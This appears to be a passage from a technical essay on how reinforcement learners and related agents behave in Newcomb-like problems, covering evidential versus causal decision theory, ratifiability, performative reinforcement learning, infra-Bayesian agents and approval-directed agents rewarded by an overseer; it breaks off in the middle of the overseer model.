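A learning agent can try actions, record the reward that followed each, and repeat whichever has brought the most reward. It needs no model of the world or formula for expected utility. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described animal learning this way in the early twentieth century and called the principle the law of effect. When a situation recurs, an animal is more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that many reinforcement learning algorithms implicitly rely on the same principle.

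When a decision recurs, the simplest version of the rule is to average the rewards that followed each option and take the option with the highest average. The rule does not refer to causes, evidence or predictors.

### From averages to EDT

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that follows this rule through a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up doing what EDT recommends. Oesterheld describes the result as trivial to prove but notes that people often find it surprising. The reasoning goes like this:

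1. In each round the agent picks an option and receives a reward *R*.
2. For each option *a*, the agent averages *R* over the rounds in which it picked *a*, and over no others.
3. If the rounds are alike and the agent picks *a* often enough, the law of large numbers takes this average towards E[*R* | *a*], the expected reward given that the agent picks *a*.
4. The agent takes the option with the highest average. Once the averages are close to their limits, this is the option with the highest E[*R* | *a*], which is EDT's choice if utility is simply the reward.

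If a predictor foresees each act with 90% accuracy, whether the agent is acting from habit or experimenting, the average payoff from one-boxing approaches $900,000 and the average from two-boxing approaches $101,000, so the agent learns to take one box. It learns this quickly, because after ten trials of each option each average is typically off by about $95,000, much less than the $799,000 gap between the limits. With a predictor that is only 51% accurate, the gap shrinks to $19,000, and the agent would need several thousand trials of each option before the gap stood out clearly from chance.

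The same records could also support two-boxing. Suppose the agent sees inside the opaque box after every round and groups its records by whether the box was full or empty. Within each group, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. CDT's formula compares the options within these groups, but the law of effect doesn't, because the agent can't see the contents when it chooses.

### What the argument requires

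The decision must recur, but exact repetition is rare outside a laboratory. Oesterheld's rule therefore refers to past problems "of a similar structure", and someone or something has to determine which problems count as similar.

The agent must also keep trying every option. Suppose it tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average payoff. There is a 10% chance that its first attempt at one-boxing pays nothing. If that happens, it never takes one box again, because the average for two-boxing is always at least $1,000.

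Finally, the problem must be stable, meaning that the chance of each reward after each option doesn't depend on the agent's recent behavior. A predictor that bases its forecasts on the agent's habits breaks this condition. So does one that can predict habitual choices but not experimental ones, like the predictor in the previous section that led an exploring agent to take both boxes.

The averages also reflect correlations in the agent's own history, which can differ from those in the population. For example, a learner might face the smoking lesion problem repeatedly, with a new chance of having the lesion in each round. It chooses by its averages, or at random when it explores, so the lesion doesn't influence its choices. Cancer is therefore equally common after smoking and after abstaining, and the learner finds that smoking gives a slightly higher reward. Its averages don't include the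 population correlation that seemed to make EDT recommend abstaining.

### An experiment with simulated robots

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this kind of learning in a simulation. Two underwater robots that cannot communicate find two leaking oil wells, and each must decide whether to repair one. If both repair, each loses 2,000. If neither does, each loses 3,000. If only one does, it loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same proportions as the twin dilemma above, since refusing to repair saves a robot 1,000 and the other's repair saves it 2,000.

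Meyer and colleagues then recast the dilemma as a Newcomb problem, in which a prediction takes the place of the other party's choice. If the prediction matches the robot's own choice with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

Repair: −2,000 × *p* − 4,000 × (1 − *p*)

No repair: −3,000 × *p* − 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

Repairing is better when *p* exceeds 0.75, as Lewis's formula also implies. (The paper sometimes describes *p* as the probability that the other party repairs. On that reading refusing would always be better by 1,000, so the threshold makes sense only if *p* is the chance of a match.)

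One learner used SARSA, a standard algorithm that moves its estimate of each action's value towards the rewards it receives, and took a random action 10% of the time. A second learner averaged its payoffs. Each played 10,000 rounds, and Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. The SARSA learner always repaired when predictions were very accurate, never repaired when accuracy was close to zero, and chose more or less at random when accuracy was near 0.75. The averaging learner behaved the same way and came even closer to the choices of a program that calculated the expected payoffs directly.

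In a second version, the other party repaired with a fixed probability, whatever the robot did. Both learners stopped repairing, as EDT and CDT both recommend when the choices are unrelated. They went back to repairing when Meyer and colleagues rewarded them with the sum of both parties' payoffs, but that changed their goal, not their decision theory. The experiment builds the correlation in by hand, so it doesn't show how predictable real robots would be to each other. It does show that ordinary learning algorithms respond to such a correlation without being specially designed to.

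### When the agent randomises

A predictor may know how likely the agent is to take one box without knowing what it will do this time. Oesterheld discussed randomisation in a separate blog post, *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (2018). In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) consider a predictor that knows only the probabilities more realistic for AI. A program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and somebody with its source code can predict the probabilities it uses.

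Suppose the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor, knowing only this, fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The averages are then:

After one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000

After two-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Over all rounds: $1,000 + *p* × $999,000

The overall average is highest when the agent always takes one box. But for any fixed *p*, two-boxing averages $1,000 more than one-boxing. An agent that responds to this difference takes both boxes more often, which lowers *p* and both averages. If it ends up always taking both boxes, it earns $1,000 a round instead of the million it could have had.

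This outcome still agrees with EDT applied to single acts, because a known *p* screens off the action from the contents of the box.

A learner whose habits have changed over time may find that one-boxing has the higher average payoff. Say it played 1,000 rounds with *p* at 0.9 and another 1,000 with *p* at 0.1. Two-boxing was ahead by $1,000 in each period. However, 900 of its 1,000 one-boxing rounds fall in the first period, when the box was usually full, and 900 of its 1,000 two-boxing rounds fall in the second, when it was usually empty. Over all 2,000 rounds, one-boxing therefore averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. A learner with a long memory may go on taking one box where a learner that relies on recent rounds would not. Reinforcement learners that estimate the value of single actions under their current policy, which the next section covers, resemble the learner that relies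 on recent rounds.

### Selecting whole policies

The randomising agent does badly because it credits single acts. A process that scores whole policies, such as evolution, can do better.

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model two populations, predictors and "predictees", whose members meet at random and play a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor forecasts a predictee's choice by observing its type. Predictees that take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities take one box, while those that ignore it take both. Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the one-boxing type when predictors can recognise it. The approach is "indirect" because evolution acts on how agents reason, which then determines their choices.

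The 90% predictor shows how strong this selection might be. If agents leave offspring in proportion to their winnings, one-boxers multiply about nine times as fast as two-boxers, and can grow from 1% of the population to 88% in three generations. If predictors can't tell the types apart, every agent has the same chance of a full box, so two-boxers get $1,000 more on average and selection favours them instead.

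Albert and Heiner also give a causal analysis to prove that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. An agent's type influences both the prediction and the choice, so being the one-boxing type causes the agent to find more money in the boxes. The result is therefore compatible with CDT's advice to acquire a one-boxing disposition in advance. But the result depends on there being only two types. An agent that could pass for a one-boxer and then take both boxes would average $901,000 and outbreed the other types, unless predictors learned to recognise it.

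Evolution strategies apply the same idea to neural networks. The training program makes many slightly altered versions of a network, runs each through whole episodes, and shifts the network's parameters towards the versions with the highest total scores. It gives no separate credit to individual actions. In the randomised Newcomb problem, a version that takes one box a little more often scores a little higher, so training pushes *p* towards 1.

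The twin prisoner's dilemma works out similarly if each version plays against an exact copy of itself. With the payoffs used earlier, a version that cooperates with probability *c* scores *c* points on average, so training favours cooperation. But if an altered version plays against the original network, which cooperates with probability *d*, it scores 2*d* − *c* on average, so versions that cooperate less do better. In a mixed population, where a version meets its own copy with probability *m* and otherwise a random member, raising *c* by a small amount changes its score by 2*m* − 1 times that amount. Selection therefore favours cooperation only if more than half of all meetings are with copies. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which states when natural selection favours helping relatives.

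Selection on policies can also produce choices that EDT does not recommend. In the variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an agent that applies the law of effect to each situation separately learns to take both boxes when it sees the million, because doing so pays $1,000 more. EDT recommends the same choice. A process that compares the total winnings of policies instead selects the policy of leaving the $1,000, because agents with that policy see the million far more often. FDT and the updateless version of EDT also recommend this policy.

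### Learning which promises to trust

The law of effect becomes less reliable when situations never repeat exactly. An agent must then compare general policies, and the comparison is biased if the agent tries them on different kinds of problem. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses from a new set of numbers between 0 and 1 each round and receives the number it picks as its reward. One policy is to take the largest number. A worse policy is to take the smallest number above one half, or the largest number if none is above one half. If the agent happens to try the first policy mostly when all the numbers are small, the second policy ends up with the higher average reward.

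Choosing at random which policy to try would remove the bias. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality that works only for agents whose environment can't predict their random choices. They propose a criterion for what they call a boundedly rational inductive agent. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a certain reward. The agent also makes its own estimate of what it will receive. The criterion has two parts:

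- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

A program can meet the criterion by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the choice and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth. All hypotheses receive a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so none is permanently excluded.

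Suppose such an agent faces a perfect predictor in repeated rounds. The hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" proves correct in every test, so the agent can't reject it forever, and its own estimate must rise to $1,000,000. Since its estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, it must actually earn that much, which it can do only by taking one box almost every time. "Take both boxes and get $1,001,000" fails whenever the agent tests it, because the predictor foresees the test and leaves the box empty. A companion theorem about random payoffs gives the same result for the predictor with 90% accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that these agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple Newcomb-like problems, although they don't work by maximising expected utility.

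The approach also handles a problem that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own program cannot. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first option would know that the second was worth 1 and choose that instead, contradicting what it knew. A boundedly rational inductive agent tests the second option now and then, gets nothing every time, and settles on the first.

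When two such agents play each other, they can learn to cooperate, but the theory does not guarantee that they will. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure alone, some pair of these agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. This includes mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma, which gives each player 1 point, while a player can secure only 0 by defecting. The proof constructs agents that usually cooperate and coordinate their tests. Whenever one tests defection, the other defects too, so hypotheses that predict a gain from defecting fail. If the agents tested independently, an agent testing defection would often find the other cooperating and score more by defecting. Whether these agents learn to cooperate therefore seems to depend a good deal on how their experiments are correlated. The results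 also describe only the long run, and an agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds first.

### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept all these results and still deny that one-boxing is rational. Two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more in each of those rounds, so a high past average does not show that one-boxing was the better option.

The formal counterpart to this complaint in machine learning is regret, the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward the best option would have given in the same circumstances. Researchers often require a learner's average regret to shrink to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues apply this standard to a Newcomb problem in which one-boxing gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2 and two-boxing gives *p*/4 more than that, where *p* is again the probability that the agent takes one box. An agent that always takes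 one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes both earns 1/4 and has no regret. Minimising regret here means choosing the policy with the lowest reward, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider undesirable. A causal theorist could answer that the predictor is responsible for the low reward, and that the agent chose the best option in the circumstances it faced.

The reply seems correct about rationality, because more rounds only make the estimate of E[*R* | *a*] more precise, and the two sides already agreed on that number. But the $1,000 advantage the causal theorist relies on is hard to find in the learner's experience. When the predictor foresees every act, agents who take both boxes earn less every round. To observe the advantage, someone would have to make the agent choose in a way the predictor could not foresee, and an evidential theorist can object that this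 is a different problem.

One-boxing by a learner is not always evidence for EDT. If the predictor bases its forecasts on past rounds, taking one box now causes the box to be fuller in later rounds, so CDT may recommend it too. Anyone inferring a learner's decision theory from its one-boxing has to rule out this causal effect first.

The reply doesn't affect what the machine will do. A designer who agrees with the causal theorist can't expect rewards alone to produce the behaviour CDT recommends if the system will learn among predictors that foresee its acts. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining learning algorithms with techniques from causal decision theory where following expected utility is undesirable. For example, the designer could have the system learn from trials that the predictors can't foresee, or give it a model in which the contents of the box are settled before it chooses.

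## Reinforcement learners that learn the value of single actions

Oesterheld showed that an agent that averages its past payoffs ends up following EDT if a predictor foresees each of its acts. The reinforcement learning algorithms that engineers use work in a similar way, but they keep revising their estimates as the agent's behaviour changes, and they choose partly at random. If the predictor knows how likely the agent is to take each action, but not which one it will take, these algorithms tend towards the choices that CDT recommends, and in some problems they never settle on a policy.

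### Q-values and choice rules

A Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), is an agent's estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. After every action the agent adjusts its estimate. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the adjustment is:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q-value in the next situation)

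The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. If the problem has only one decision, γ is 0 and the estimate moves towards the latest reward. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 8 becomes 8.2 after a reward of 10.

The agent also needs a rule for turning Q-values into choices. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with a small probability ε it takes a different one. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where β is called the temperature. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9, a softmax agent picks the one with the higher value 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.995% of the time at temperature 0.1. Designers often lower ε or the temperature during training, so that the agent explores a lot at first and eventually almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

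### When the reward depends on the policy

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which the reward and the next situation can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. Someone with the agent's source code might be unable to read these probabilities from it, but could estimate them by running the program many times. Partly for this reason, Bell and colleagues mostly study continuous problems, where a small change in the policy changes the rewards only slightly.

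Their version of Newcomb's problem is the one with a randomising agent from the previous section, with smaller payoffs. The agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full box is worth 10, and taking both boxes adds 5. The expected rewards are:

After one-boxing: 10*p*

After two-boxing: 5 + 10*p*

For the policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*

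As before, the best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 here. But the Q-value of two-boxing ends up 5 higher than that of one-boxing whatever *p* is, so if the agent settles on a policy, it settles on *p* = 0 and earns 5.

A softmax agent moves towards this policy as its temperature falls. Once its Q-values match the average rewards under its current policy, its odds of taking one box at temperature β are e^(−5/β) to 1. It therefore takes one box 38% of the time at temperature 10, 27% at temperature 5 and less than 1% at temperature 1. At every temperature, it earns less on average than an agent that chooses by coin toss, which earns 7.5.

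The usual guarantees for Q-learning depend on the fact that, in ordinary decision processes, an agent following an optimal policy can't do better by deviating once. This doesn't hold for one-boxing here, because an agent that always takes one box could raise its payoff to 15 by taking both once.

Bell and colleagues' practical example is a self-driving car that decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively that day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial will probably favour careful driving. Once many careful cars are on the road, drivers learn that they rarely take risks, and may cut in front of them or refuse them right of way. Journeys then take longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Researchers and journalists have reported people bullying timid self-driving cars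 in this way.

Giving way corresponds to taking both boxes. On any one occasion it is the better choice, given how other drivers already expect the car to behave, but a reputation for always giving way leaves the car worse off. A fleet that learned the value of each manoeuvre from its own journeys could therefore give way more and more often and get worse results. Real traffic is only partly like this, since most of what happens to a car depends on what it does at the time, and Bell and colleagues think the same is true of most applications.

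### Why learners settle only on ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward of all available actions, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner is greedy in the limit and its Q-values are accurate in the limit, its policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one. A learner is greedy in the limit if it eventually almost always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Its Q-values are accurate in the limit if they approach the true values under its policy whenever that policy converges.

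The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to a limit that gives positive probability to one action although another is better. Since the Q-values eventually rank the better action higher, an agent that is greedy in the limit takes the worse action with a probability that falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption. Q-learning and two related methods meet the accuracy condition in continuous problems if they store a separate value for each action, try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The theorem also covers agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network, as long as the estimates become accurate.

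An agent that stops exploring might never find out that a neglected action has become the better one. For such agents, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the limit must be weakly ratifiable. This means that all the actions the policy still takes must be equally good, though those it has dropped may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing, so an agent that stopped exploring while it was still taking one box could go on earning 10.

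The best policy may fail even the weak test. In another of their examples, the first of two actions is worth 1 − 100(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the probability of taking it, and the second is always worth 1 less. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. Because the first action is always better than the second, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking the first, which earns −24.

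Every continuous problem has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, and some have several. Suppose an agent and an opponent using the same policy each name a letter, and each gets 2 if both say "a", 1 if both say "b" and 0 otherwise. Always saying "a", always saying "b" and saying "a" a third of the time are all ratifiable. A learner that starts out saying "a" less than a third of the time gets a higher average reward from "b", so it drifts towards always saying "b", which gets it 1 instead of 2.

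Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe almost the same idea in different terms. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it, and performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more after the environment reacted to that other policy. They study repeated retraining, in which a company deploys a policy, observes how the world responds, then finds and deploys the best policy for that world. They prove that this process converges to a stable policy if the world reacts smoothly and the objective includes a penalty strong enough to keep each new policy from changing too sharply. The stable policy may still earn less than the optimal one.

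### How close this comes to causal decision theory

When a learner compares its actions under a fixed policy, the predictor's information is fixed too. CDT likewise holds the contents of the box fixed when it compares actions. As a result, the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and the only one in the twin prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Bell and colleagues note that, in any symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

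Yet the learner's algorithm contains nothing about causes, and it agrees with CDT only because, once the policy is known, the action gives no further information about the prediction. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor could foresee each action with fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary decision process, and the same program would learn to take one box. So Q-learners follow CDT only in settings where the environment responds to the policy.

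Ratifiability is also a stricter requirement than CDT's basic formula, which ranks actions by the agent's current beliefs, whether or not the agent would still approve of its choice after making it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. The difference matters most in problems where the agent would have a reason to regret any definite choice.

### Learners that never settle

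In Death in Damascus, a problem due to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and kill the agent if the agent is there. Death has already chosen the city by predicting where the agent will go. An agent that leans towards Damascus therefore has reason to go to Aleppo, and vice versa, so CDT's advice changes with the agent's beliefs about what it will do. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy gives it, and survival is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy.

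An ε-greedy agent can't adopt this policy, because it always favours whichever action has the higher Q-value. The theorem therefore implies that it can't converge to any policy if it keeps exploring. Softmax agents can mix their actions evenly, and in many problems they converge if the temperature falls slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If *x* is the probability of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 10 − 5*x* and Damascus is worth 10*x*. These are equal at *x* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, worth about 6.7. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule, softmax reliably reached this policy when cooling was slow but often failed to when cooling was fast.

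Even if a learner's policy never settles, the share of rounds in which it takes each action might converge. For problems with a single situation and exploration that fades away, Bell and colleagues prove that if the shares converge, every action with a positive share must earn the same reward when the agent always takes that action. In the asymmetric problem, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always going to Damascus earns 0. An ε-greedy agent whose shares converge must therefore go to one city almost every time. That city must be Aleppo, because an agent that mostly went to Damascus would soon discover that Aleppo was better. The agent then earns about 5, less than the 6.7 it could have earned by mixing the two actions.

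This kind of instability can also keep an agent cooperating. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a Q-learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowered its reward by ½ in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. They set the discount factor to 0 so that the agent would ignore the next round, and they expected it to defect. With ε at 0.1, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. They attribute this to the correlation between present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards.

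A similar cycle can occur in the Newcomb example. Suppose an ε-greedy agent mostly takes one box and averages nearly 10. When it explores by taking both, it gets about 15, and after a few such trials two-boxing has the higher average. The agent switches to two-boxing, but the predictor reads the new policy, so taking both boxes now yields only about 5. The average for two-boxing soon falls below 10, and the agent switches back. Its average for one-boxing stays high because it hardly ever takes one box while its policy is to take both. This agent takes one box in nearly every round but never converges, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. An agent that starts out mostly taking both boxes doesn't switch to one-boxing in this way, because one-boxing yields almost nothing under that policy.

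Someone who wants the agent to defect can break the correlation by moving learners among several copies of the environment, so that each one inherits the results of another's last action. Krueger and colleagues tested this on population-based training, which replaces poorly performing learners with copies of better ones and had also produced cooperation. Moving the learners reduced cooperation nearly to the low level of learners trained without population-based training.

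Softmax agents can also fail to converge, however slowly their temperature falls. Bell and colleagues show this with the Repellor Problem, which has three actions arranged in a circle. Each action's reward includes the probability of the next action in the circle, and this part alone would resemble rock-paper-scissors. While all three probabilities are above one quarter, each action also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability and is about five times that probability near the even mixture. An action that becomes slightly more likely therefore becomes more rewarding, so the agent moves away from the even mixture, which is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax agents whose temperature falls to zero, almost surely never converges on this problem.

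Bell and colleagues only conjecture the same for a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses its move using the agent's own probabilities, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Their evidence is five simulated runs each of a softmax agent and an ε-greedy agent. The ε-greedy agent switched between increasingly long spells of rock, paper and scissors. They believe that even the share of rounds in which it plays each move never converges, but they have not proved this either.

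Failing to converge isn't necessarily bad for the agent in this game. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and it averages −3, the worst result of any policy. If the agent always plays rock, so does its opponent, and every round is a draw. An agent that plays the same move for long spells therefore averages close to 0, apart from its losses when it explores or switches.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, offers a way to assess learners like this one. The learner draws a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to the policy drawn. The mixture is stable if no single policy would have earned more in the same set of environments. For example, an equal mixture of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" earns 0, while playing rock in all three environments would average (0 − 10 + 1)/3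 = −3. This mixture is stable, although none of the three policies is stable by itself.

In the Newcomb example, even a stable mixture must almost never take one box, because always taking both boxes against the same predictions would earn more than any mixture by 5 times the mixture's average *p*. Mandal proves that, however abruptly the environment reacts, a suitable algorithm always approaches a local form of stability, in which the learner could not gain by making small changes to its choices. A completely different policy might still do better if it led to situations that the learner rarely visits, and Mandal constructs a problem in which every mixture has this weakness.

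### Learning the value of whole policies

The obvious remedy is to evaluate policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues mention training a network that takes a policy as input and predicts its reward. This avoids the problem in principle, but they leave open how practical it is.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably finds a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. Like evolution strategies, the algorithm tries slightly altered versions of the policy, lets the environment react to each, and moves the policy toward the versions that do better.

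Chen and Huang add a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, to the reward to help the algorithm converge. The best policy in the Newcomb example then has odds of e^(5/λ) to 1 in favour of one-boxing. A softmax learner at temperature λ has the same odds in favour of two-boxing. Both agents receive the same rewards from the same predictor and differ only in whether they credit those rewards to policies or to actions.

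The guarantee holds only if the environment reacts smoothly, the agent visits every situation often enough, and the bonus for randomness is large compared with the environment's reactions. The method could also be expensive outside a simulation. For example, a car company would have to put fleets with slightly different driving styles on the road and wait for other drivers to learn the difference before it could compare them.

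Meulemans and colleagues propose another alternative, self-predicting agents that treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. They object that ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy on past data, although other learners will have changed by the time the agent uses that policy. They prove that their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The proof requires that each agent's hypotheses include a true description of the whole world, including the agent.

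### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Kosoy's work on incomplete models, drops the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses describe the world completely and correctly. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy whose worst result, among those its hypotheses allow, is best. It assigns no probabilities to the questions those hypotheses leave open.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how such an agent can reason about a perfect predictor. The agent's model leaves open which policy the predictor has forecast, with a branch for each possibility. A branch in which the agent acts against the forecast is a logical contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss. Suppose winning $1,000,000 has a loss of 0 and winning $1,000 has a loss of 1. The only consistent branch has a loss of 0 if the agent one-boxes and 1 if it two-boxes, so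 the agent takes one box.

The same method recommends refusing to pay the honest researcher who sends a demand about a possible scandal. It also recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Kosoy had thought in 2019 was beyond learning with incomplete models. It fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor puts in the million only if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Even an agent with that policy must consider the possibility that the predictor wrongly expects it to take everything and leaves the second box empty. The agent would then never see both boxes full, so it would never act against the prediction, and the worst case is an empty second box whatever its policy.

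This problem goes away if the predictor makes occasional errors. Suppose it fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take everything. In each round, the agent then has a 1% chance of seeing a full box and contradicting the forecast. After 500 rounds, the branch in which the predictor is wrong every time has less than 1% of its original weight. If the agent expects to play for long enough, leaving the $1,000 becomes its best policy.

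Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in May 2026 (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They first checked that it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when its hypotheses fully specify the probabilities.

Their Newcomb problem pays 10 for a full opaque box and 1 for the transparent one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and has accuracy *A*. If the policy one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *p* × (2*A* − 1) + (1 − *A*). Raising *p* therefore increases the expected payoff when 10 × (2*A* − 1) is greater than 1, which requires *A* to exceed 0.55. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it. It also found the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the game of naming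 letters.

These results are limited evidence about learning, because the agent already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in the Newcomb problem and calculated the value of each candidate policy. Any program that compared whole policies with the same information would choose the same way. A Q-learner, by contrast, has to discover the rewards by acting.

Two further experiments tested how the agent handles uncertainty. In one, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines. An opponent could change their payout probabilities every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed it an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison could do worse, but Aryal and colleagues had made them certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and acknowledge that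 a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

In the other experiment, one machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

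| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster suffered by the Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but it did no better than the Bayesian agent with correct expectations. When most worlds were safe, its caution lowered its reward. Choosing the worse machine in a safe world loses 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 rounds of avoiding a trap that did not exist.

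The program handles only problems with a single situation, a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses. Its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended it to sequential decisions or combined it with neural networks. Nobody has shown that such an agent can learn from experience alone that a predictor is reading its policy.

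## Agents rewarded by an overseer

The learners in the last two sections received rewards from their surroundings, such as the money in a box. Many AI systems are instead rewarded by an overseer, who has to estimate how good an action was. Evidential and causal theorists make this estimate differently in Newcomb-like problems. A single system may therefore contain two decision theories, one in how the overseer scores actions and one in how the agent searches for a high score.

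### Acting for approval

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent of this kind in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. A human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, since Arthur predicts his ratings. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win.

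Christiano favors this design partly because it avoids locking in early mistakes. An AI that pursues a fixed goal may be unable to repair a bad choice of decision theory. An approval-directed AI does what its overseer most approves of in each situation, so nobody has to choose a theory before the situation arises.

Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh assigns the ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano recommends ratings that reflect the utilities of the possible outcomes, with a small penalty for needless caution and a very large one for driving onto a bridge that collapses.

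### Oesterheld's model

Oesterheld turns this idea into a model in which the reward is an estimate of utility. The agent takes an action *a*. The overseer sees the action and may also make an observation *o* of the world. The overseer knows everything the agent knows, and may have further information *e* about how to calculate the reward, such as human values that nobody could express in the agent's program. The designer's preferences are a utility function *U* over possible histories of the world. The overseer can estimate *U* in two ways:

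EDT overseer: reward = E[*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*]

CDT overseer: reward = E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*, *e*]

The agent cares only about its reward *R*, and it too can compare its actions in two ways:

EDT agent: E[*R* | *a*]

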